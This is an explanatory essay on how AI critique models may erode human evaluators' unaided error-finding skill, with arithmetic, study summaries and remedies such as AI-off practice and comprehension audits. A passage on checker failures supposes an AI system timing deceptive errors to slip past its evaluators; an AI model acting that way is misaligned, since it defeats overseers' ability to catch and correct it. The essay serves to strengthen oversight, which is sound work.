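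The variety of errors could either weaken or help preserve an evaluator's skill. If a critique model catches all the common errors, the evaluator is left with a few others of various kinds and gets little practice on any one kind. But an evaluator who meets many kinds of error can't rely on recognising a few familiar patterns, as some of the airline pilots seem to have done in training. Evaluators also need subject knowledge. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors sometimes missed bugs because they did not know the particular Python library. If a critique model always supplies such knowledge, evaluators could fail to learn it, much as Shen and Tamkin's engineers learned less about debugging with an assistant.

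The problem a developer faces depends on how long people stay in the job. Jain's raters signed up for one to three hours at a time, which is too short to lose an established skill. A workforce that changes every few months would lose little skill but might never form it. Gan and Gan include turnover in their account, since departures reduce an organisation's stock of skill and experienced recruits add to it. A developer that hires people who already review code elsewhere could keep a capable workforce even if the job teaches them nothing. The risk of deskilling is probably greatest among specialists who stay for years, always read the critique first and rarely learn which of their judgments were wrong.

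### Why a team score can hide the loss

Suppose that a critique model catches 80% of errors, and that an evaluator working alone would catch 50%. Suppose too that the evaluator accepts every correct objection, and is as good at finding the errors the model misses as at finding any others. Out of 100 errors, the model flags 80 and the evaluator finds half of the remaining 20, so together they catch 90. In general,

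team detection = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*

where *m* is the model's detection rate and *h* is the evaluator's.

If the evaluator's detection rate falls to 40%, they find eight of the 20 unflagged errors instead of ten, and the team catches 88 instead of 90.

| | Flagged by the model | Found only by the evaluator | Caught by the team | Evaluator's rate on unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator at 50% | 80 | 10 of 20 | 90 | 50% |
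| Evaluator at 40% | 80 | 8 of 20 | 88 | 40% |
| Evaluator at 40%, better model | 90 | 4 of 10 | 94 | 40% |

The evaluator's ability has fallen by a fifth, but the team score has dropped by only two points because the model catches four out of five of the errors the evaluator now misses. The drop would be smaller with a better model. If the model caught 95% of errors, the same decline would lower the team score by half a point.

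A change that small is hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a company would need more than 3,800 planted errors in each of two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88% in the share of errors caught. It would need fewer than 400 in each test to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share the evaluator catches unaided.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most realistic case, because developers keep improving their models. The company replaces its critique model during the year, and the team score rises from 90 to 94. The company couldn't tell from that score that the evaluator had become worse at finding what the model misses. If it then had to switch the model off, detection would fall to 40%, rather than the 50% it would have fallen to a year earlier.

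A two-point drop in the share of errors caught is not always trivial. Out of 100 errors, the number that get past both the critique model and the evaluator rises from 10 to 12, an increase of a fifth. If the two extra errors are the kind that teach a model to deceive its raters, they could matter more than the 88 that the team caught.

### When the evaluator and the model miss the same errors

The example assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to find an error whether or not the model caught it. Often this won't be true, because an error subtle enough for a good model to miss may well be subtle for people too. If the evaluator finds half of all errors when working alone but only a fifth of those the model misses, the team catches 84 out of 100, not 90. If the evaluator finds none of the errors the model misses, the team catches 80, the same as the model alone.

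The overlap between what is difficult for people and for critique models is not always large. On the sentences that were hardest for Jain's AI fact-checker, its accuracy fell much further than that of unaided people, so the two had difficulty with somewhat different sentences. This result comes from one task and one 2024 model, and the overlap has to be measured again for each new critique model.

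The critique can also change how the evaluator searches. An answer with three comments may look as if someone has already checked it, and an answer with none may look clean. Of the cancers that their software missed, the British breast-screening readers described earlier found far fewer when using the software than when reading alone. A similar effect would lower the evaluator's contribution even if their unaided skill were intact, so a developer can't calculate a team's performance from separate tests of the person and the model.

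People don't accept every correct objection, either. Jain's raters gave the wrong answer about one time in seven even when they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and correct verdict. If the evaluator in the example rejected 15% of the model's correct flags, the team would catch 68 flagged errors and 10 unflagged ones, or 78 in all, which is fewer than the 80 the model would catch alone. The evaluator might still be useful for rejecting false objections, as CriticGPT's reviewers were.

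A decline in skill might also affect some errors more than others. Working alone, the evaluator in the example at first finds 40 of the 80 errors that the model flags and 10 of the 20 that it misses. Suppose this total then falls from 50 to 40. If all ten lost errors are ones that the model flags, the team still catches 90, and the loss shows only when the evaluator works without the model. If all ten are ones that the model misses, the team catches 80. Skill decay would tend to cause the first kind of loss, because people stop practising on the errors that the model flags. A general habit of searching less would do more damage while the model is in use, because it would also affect the errors that the model misses.

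Developers often ask several people to judge the same answer, assuming their mistakes will partly cancel out, but a shared critique can lead them to make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI-generated critique of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and then rated the paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, this is only an illustration, and the critique may have helped them agree on a fair score. But if the critique was wrong, their agreement would make a mistaken score look well supported. McAleese and colleagues suggest that using critique models in training may similarly remove some human biases but introduce new and more consistent ones.

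### What Anthropic's staff said about supervising Claude

Engineers at AI companies have used AI heavily for longer than most people, and some already worry about losing the skills they need to check it. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half thought they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so most were still supervising closely.

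The report calls the problem the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires checking its code, which takes the skills that may fade if Claude writes most of the code. One employee, less concerned about personal skill than about safety, said, "I worry much more about the oversight and supervision problem." Another explained that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but builds a picture of how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person never does that reading.

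A security engineer described a case that required this skill. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like one a talented but inexperienced engineer might suggest, and it took experience to see what was wrong with it.

Other staff were relaxed. One admitted to losing software engineering skills but thought those skills would come back if needed. Another said that Claude still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning. A third questioned the idea of getting rusty, because it assumes that programming will one day return to how it was before AI. To avoid losing their skills, some occasionally did a task by hand that they knew Claude could do.

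These are the engineers' opinions, and nobody tested their skills. Their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The models they used were also much less capable than today's. But opportunities for practice seem to have been shrinking already. In Anthropic's usage logs, the longest run of actions its coding agent took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 per session in February 2025 to 21.2 in August, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

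### Should developers pay to keep the skill?

Gan and Gan argue that an organisation has to maintain checking skill deliberately, before it needs it. Part of their case is arithmetic. Suppose a company needs a skill level of 1 to cope without its checker, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. A company that starts at exactly 1 will be down to 0.73 by the fourth period. To avoid falling below 1 before the training helps, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Waiting until the checker fails to retrain people would therefore be too late.

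A checker's failures may not be random. In one simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average, but far more when the checker fails. An AI system trying to get errors past its evaluators would do best to wait for such a failure. Requiring the organisation always to be able to catch at least half of errors unaided protects against this, and adds about 15% to its costs in the simulation. That figure depends on invented parameters, but it shows that a modest reserve of unaided skill need not be ruinously expensive.

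The best reply is that a company can often protect itself more cheaply by adding a second checker, adding a delay or tolerating more false alarms. In the same simulation, raising the accepted rate of false alarms from 5% to 20% increases detection at the moment of failure from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill.

Evaluators who produce training data can usually wait until a critique model is available again, so a company could reasonably decide not to pay for much practice without one. Waiting is less practical when people have to approve an agent's actions as they happen. It also doesn't help if the company has lost confidence in all its critique models at once, for instance because they share a flaw. The case for keeping a reserve of people who can find errors unaided is strongest there.

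A better critique model can make human skill less valuable, but Gan and Gan find an exception where an organisation tolerates very few false alarms (less than about 2.3%) and detection is still low. There, neither the person's evidence nor the tool's is enough on its own to justify an alarm, so improving one makes the other more useful. As critique models get better, fewer evaluators are likely to be in this position.

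### Do AI agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, the job itself makes even conscientious people worse at overseeing, because they have to follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions and approve step after step.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI assistance, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine only returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them, which is much more demanding. This distinction is fair, but it makes the argument weaker when applied to evaluators who use critique models. They usually have a finished answer, a list of criticisms and time to read both, so their work is much more like assessing search results than supervising an agent in real time.

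Much of their evidence also concerns tiredness, deference and people's own reports of losing focus. These problems could disappear with a break or a better interface, whereas lost knowledge would not return that way. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a little evidence against a rapid, lasting decline, because people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people with less. Skill in Python did seem to matter, as beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Heavy users of agents may have started out as better programmers, which could hide a decline.

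The experiment better supports a short-lived loss of vigilance. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed a task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but a single success may be enough to make people relax. If so, an evaluator whose critique model is nearly always right would be less vigilant for most of the working day.

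### Could critiques teach evaluators to find errors?

A more hopeful view is that evaluators can learn from critiques, since each correct one shows them an error and often explains it. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT look for problems in ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it raised a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who worked without critiques rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. If the developer sent those critiques back to the first reviewers, they would learn about errors they had overlooked, an opportunity that ordinary evaluation work seldom offers.

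Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that aim to improve raters over time, but leave this to future work. The Polish trainees who did better after learning colonoscopy with software are the most encouraging example so far, although there were only three.

However, people can read many good explanations and learn little. In the first news experiment, talking to a chatbot helped people a great deal at the time but left them no better at judging new items alone. Whether a critique teaches anything probably depends on when the evaluator reads it. Someone who has already searched an answer and missed the error learns something about their own blind spots, while someone who reads the critique first only confirms that the error is there. No critique can teach an evaluator about the errors the model misses, which are the ones that most need a person to find them.

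Both views could be right about different evaluators. To find out, a developer could show half of its evaluators the critique immediately and the other half only after they had submitted their own list of errors. Some months later, it could test everyone without the model.

### What if people could not find the errors anyway?

The most radical objection is that unaided skill is already close to worthless for the hardest work. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help, and models have improved greatly since. If an evaluator working alone can find only 4% of the errors in a long proof and a critique model catches 80%, halving the evaluator's ability would lower the team's rate only from 80.8% to 80.4%. The developer would do better to spend its money on a second critique model than on keeping evaluators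 in practice.

For some tasks this is surely correct, and Gan and Gan accept that their argument doesn't cover errors that people can't evaluate. But an average of 4% can hide a few kinds of error that people find easily and models don't. A developer would have to know that no such errors exist before letting evaluators lose the skill, and the only way to find out is to have skilled people look for them.

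Evaluators also need much of the same knowledge to judge a critique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could cancel out the benefit of having a person there. A mathematician who would never have spotted a gap in a proof may still recognise it once a critique model points to the right line, and may also recognise when the model is wrong about a gap. Evaluators could keep this ability long after they lose the ability to search for errors, provided they still understand the subject. If the work is too advanced for them to judge even a critique, practice at finding errors will not restore meaningful oversight, and the developer needs another check that does not depend on the evaluator's approval.

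## Ways to measure and preserve unaided skill

AccComp's managers had years of correct reports but no record of what their accountants could do alone. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to avoid this gap by auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

An AI developer could do the same with a bank of answers whose errors are known because someone planted them or experts later confirmed them. Some answers should have no errors, so that the test also measures false alarms. Evaluators would judge some items with the critique model's comments and others in AI-free sessions. The days for these sessions should be chosen at random, because supervisors would probably pick quiet days with easy work. Half of the evaluators should get set A in the first test and set B in the second, and the other half should get the reverse. Otherwise a harder second set could look like a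 loss of skill.

Evaluators should also know when the critique model is turned off. If they see no comments and assume the model found nothing, they may search less, and the result would partly measure overreliance.

The comparison group is harder to arrange because few developers will want to withhold a good tool from part of their staff for a year. The staggered rollout that Gan and Gan propose eventually gives everyone the tool, but the comparison ends when the last team gets it.

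### How many items a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in unaided detection from 50% to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The standard formula for the number of items in each test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target. All of these items must contain an error, and the clean ones come on top.

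The formula treats every item as independent, but a good evaluator does well on most items and a weak one does badly on most. When a developer compares two different groups of evaluators, it has to multiply the number of items by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per evaluator and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. With 20 items each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and each group needs about 1,130 items from 57 evaluators. Giving a few people more items does not solve the problem. At that correlation, 30 evaluators can never provide as much information as 300 independent items, however many they judge.

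The correlation between one person's answers can be much higher than 0.1. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave several hundred adults six fraction problems to solve alone. The spread of their scores implies a correlation of about a third, so six answers from one person gave little more information than two answers from different people. Trained evaluators probably differ less in skill than the public does at fractions.

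Testing the same evaluators before and after removes most of this problem, because stable differences between people cancel out. About 390 items per test is then enough if everyone's skill changes by a similar amount. But a comparison group adds two more scores, each with its own sampling error, which roughly doubles the requirement to 780 items in each of the four tests. At 50 minutes per item, the typical time for McAleese's code reviews, that takes about 2,600 hours, or roughly 33 hours for each of 80 evaluators. A large AI company could do this once a year, but a small team could probably detect only a much larger decline.

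### AI-off practice

The most direct remedy is AI-off practice, which van de Sande and colleagues define as periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic AI-off sessions for doctors training in endoscopy, along with structured assessments and specific teaching on serrated polyps. AI-off practice is meant to help trainees develop the skill and to keep experienced staff using it, much as aviation regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand.

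The colonoscopy evidence gives little support to scheduled unaided practice, though the idea is sensible. After the Polish centres installed CADe, endoscopists still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without it. That is far more unaided work than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the fall reflected a real change in their skill, unaided work alone did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also did about half of their colonoscopies without AI and showed no decline, but nobody knows whether they would have declined with less unaided work.

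Practice may work better if people learn what they missed. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp on an AI-free day normally never finds out, but an evaluator who works through items with known errors can see the full list straight afterwards. A trial could give two groups the same AI-off sessions but provide this feedback to only one, and it could also vary the amount of practice.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

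Evaluators could instead search every answer for errors themselves before the critique appears. This gives them daily practice and produces a continuous record of what each person finds alone. The record may understate their ability if they search less thoroughly because they know help is coming.

The main drawbacks are the extra time and the loss of goodwill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. This considerably reduced overreliance, but people disliked it. A developer that pays by the item would also have to raise the rate, or evaluators would have a reason to rush the first search.

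If people overrely on AI less today, that does not show they will keep their unaided skill for longer. The trial of delayed critiques proposed in the previous section would test whether they do.

### Explanations designed to teach

Most AI explanations give the reasons for the AI's choice. Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make. In their system, one model chooses an answer and a second predicts what an average person would choose. The system then finds where the two choices differ, and a language model explains only that difference.

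A reviewer might learn from an ordinary critique of a program that a function fails when a list is empty. A critique that also explains why the bug is easy to miss would add that reviewers tend to accept the function because it passes its tests, none of which uses an empty list. The reviewer can use that explanation to decide where to look next time.

In the experiment, 628 participants chose suitable exercises for people. Those who saw explanations aimed at a likely mistake improved their own decision-making significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Participants seemed to learn less when explanations contrasted the AI's choice with a random alternative, which suggests that predicting the actual mistake matters, though this difference was only marginally significant.

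Another group chose first and then saw an explanation of how the AI's choice differed from theirs. They learned no more than people who were immediately shown how the AI's choice differed from the one they were predicted to make, and they felt less competent and less in control. A well-targeted explanation might therefore provide some of the benefit of judging first without the annoyance.

Building such a tool for evaluators requires data on their mistakes, which a developer would already have if it ran the tests described above. But the experiment measured short-term learning among people new to the task, so it is unknown whether these explanations help experts keep a skill for a year.

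### Feedback on handing over the thinking

Maier and colleagues tried to make people notice how they were using the assistant, but did not restrict it. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more without AI. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only when asked.

After each practice problem, some participants read a short message written by a language model. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested an aspect of their understanding to watch, but did not tell them to ask for less help. Other participants earned points based on how much of the work they did themselves. A correct answer was worth 10 points without help or with general guidance, 5 if the assistant supplied an intermediate result, and 1 if it supplied the full answer. The points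 had no cash value.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues estimated the effect of feedback by comparing the two groups that received it with the two AI groups that did not. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Test scores were between five and six percentage points higher with feedback. Both results were significant under the one-sided tests the researchers had planned, but would narrowly miss significance under the more usual two-sided test.

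Unaided, the feedback group scored 67% and the group that never had AI scored 65%, a difference well within chance. At best, then, the messages brought people back to where they would have been without the assistant.

It is also uncertain whether AI use caused any harm to undo. The AI-only group scored three points below the no-AI group. This difference was not statistically significant, but with a group of this size, the study could easily have missed a loss of several points. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever took an answer from the AI, and Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for one made people less likely to do so.

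The feedback messages mainly made participants less likely to request one full answer after another. After asking for one full answer, participants asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. But the messages did not make participants better at predicting their own test scores. The messages may have worked because participants felt watched or mildly guilty, in which case the effect could wear off as the messages become familiar.

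People in the points group, by contrast, asked for less help of every kind but did no better on the test. An evaluator whose employer rewards fewer clicks on the critique might likewise avoid useful help without learning anything. A message such as "you accepted the last 12 objections without opening the code" would be easy to add to an evaluation tool. The fraction experiment gives some reason to try it, though its test came minutes after practice and measured a skill that people were still refreshing.

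### Moving people between jobs

Rotation temporarily moves evaluators from critique-assisted work to tasks that require an unaided search, such as planting errors for tests or looking for what the critique model missed. It also spreads knowledge, so one resignation does less damage than AccComp suffered when it lost its key user.

The evidence for rotation is indirect. Airline pilots who made frequent landings flew more precisely than those who seldom landed, which suggests that a period of frequent practice could restore some precision, but the pilots in that research were not rotated back to frequent landings to test this. Rotation also has a drawback, because a person who changes subject every few months may never learn any one subject deeply enough to find its subtler errors. Moving people between tasks within the same subject would avoid much of that problem.

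### What the endoscopy curriculum asks for

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026) sets out six statements from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Endoscopists should have basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI. They should understand how the AI works and get practical training with approved systems. They should know about biases such as trusting the AI too much or ignoring it after one mistake, and they should not rely on it alone for decisions. Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after they introduce AI.

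Between 90% and 99% of voters agreed with each statement. The statements reflect expert consensus, and Mori and colleagues say they could not formally grade the evidence because prospective studies were lacking. They make no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn without it first.

The monitoring statement is the most relevant to skill loss. Mori and colleagues add that a hospital might withdraw the AI if monitoring reveals unwanted effects, and that a period without it might be needed to see how it has affected endoscopists' abilities. None of the six statements recommends regular practice without AI, though Kopylov helped write both the curriculum and the letter recommending such practice for trainees.

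A decline in any one person will be hard to catch through monitoring. By the formula above, detecting a fall in ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. A department may do that many, but a single endoscopist would need a long time. Tests on recorded videos with known polyps would take less time, because every video can contain a polyp.

In their letter *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) suggest also measuring false alarms and lesions found between examinations. They would rather teach trainees to work with AI than withhold it, and propose simulations in which the AI and the trainee disagree. This would train people to weigh the AI's suggestions, but a trainee who always sees a suggestion gets no practice at searching alone. The simulations could easily include some cases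 without AI to provide that practice.

### Comprehension audits for AI research

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose a stricter check for companies that use AI to build AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence, held at short notice, and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to understand it well enough to explain it. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

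The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the staff can show that they understand it. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Individuals face no penalty, so that they are less likely to hide what they don't know. If an expert on an important system leaves, those who build on that person's work have about two months to relearn it. Auditors also rotate, so that new people periodically examine each team.

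If a fraction *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding one confined to a single team.

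Bodkin and colleagues also studied human code review in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code. These changes nearly offset each other, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. If so, the drop would reflect a shortage of attention and would be weak evidence about their skill.

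No company has yet tried these audits. They would miss some weaknesses in error detection, because people can explain their own work fluently and still overlook a fault in it. Auditors could test for this by showing staff a copy of their code with a planted bug and asking them to find it. The proposal's main strength is that a bad result has consequences, whereas at AccComp no one had to act on the gaps in the accountants' knowledge until clients complained.

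### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the competence of people who oversee AI, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, though Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

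In July 2026 the EU postponed both duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028. Colonoscopy software is a medical device, so it would probably fall into the later group. Annex III systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030.

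A related duty does apply now under Article 4, which requires organisations to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy. It used to require them to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this because the stricter duty had proved burdensome, particularly for smaller firms. As AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains, organisations need not guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

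None of these provisions explicitly requires testing whether overseers can do the task without AI. A regulator could read "necessary competence" as requiring such a test once Article 26 applies, but a person can know how an AI tool works without being able to find what it missed. The oversight duties also cover only high-risk systems, which probably don't include a critique model that a developer uses internally to judge answers.

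### The cost of working without the AI

The obvious objection to AI-off practice is that it withholds a useful tool. If CADe raises ADR by eight points, as the randomised trials suggest, a hospital that does one colonoscopy in twenty without it will miss adenomas in about four more patients per thousand colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues reply that this harm is uncertain because some observational studies found no benefit from CADe. That uncertainty is a reason to run better trials, but it would not reassure a patient who has been told that the software helps.

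The reduction in error detection caused by unaided practice is easier to calculate for evaluators. In the earlier example, an evaluator catches 50% of errors alone and 90% with the critique model. If evaluators judge one answer in twenty without the model, overall detection falls to 88%. A decline in their unaided skill from 50% to 40% would also lower detection with the model to 88%. While the model works, practising on live work would therefore reduce detection by as much as the skill decline it prevents. It would be a net benefit only if the model failed or had to be withdrawn.

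Much of this risk is avoidable. Evaluators can practise on old answers with known errors, and endoscopists can practise on recorded videos, without putting anyone at risk. A developer can also let an evaluator judge a live answer alone and send the AI's critique to a second person before anyone uses the verdict. The errors still get caught, and the only drawback is the extra time. This kind of second check is harder with live patients, because a doctor can't easily repeat a colonoscopy to see what the software would have marked.

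People may search harder in simulated practice when they know it is a test, so a good score may not reflect how they perform in routine work. Recorded videos also test whether endoscopists recognise a polyp on the screen, but not whether they move the camera well enough to bring it into view. Occasional live sessions are still useful for checking that the skill carries over, but they can be much less frequent than the simulated practice.

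A more basic objection is that some skills are not worth keeping. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications with the same keyhole and robotic techniques, which makes the older skill less necessary.

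For each kind of error, an AI developer could test whether a second, independent checker reliably catches what the first one misses. If it does, evaluators can stop practising on those errors. If only people catch them, the developer should keep testing and training people to find them.
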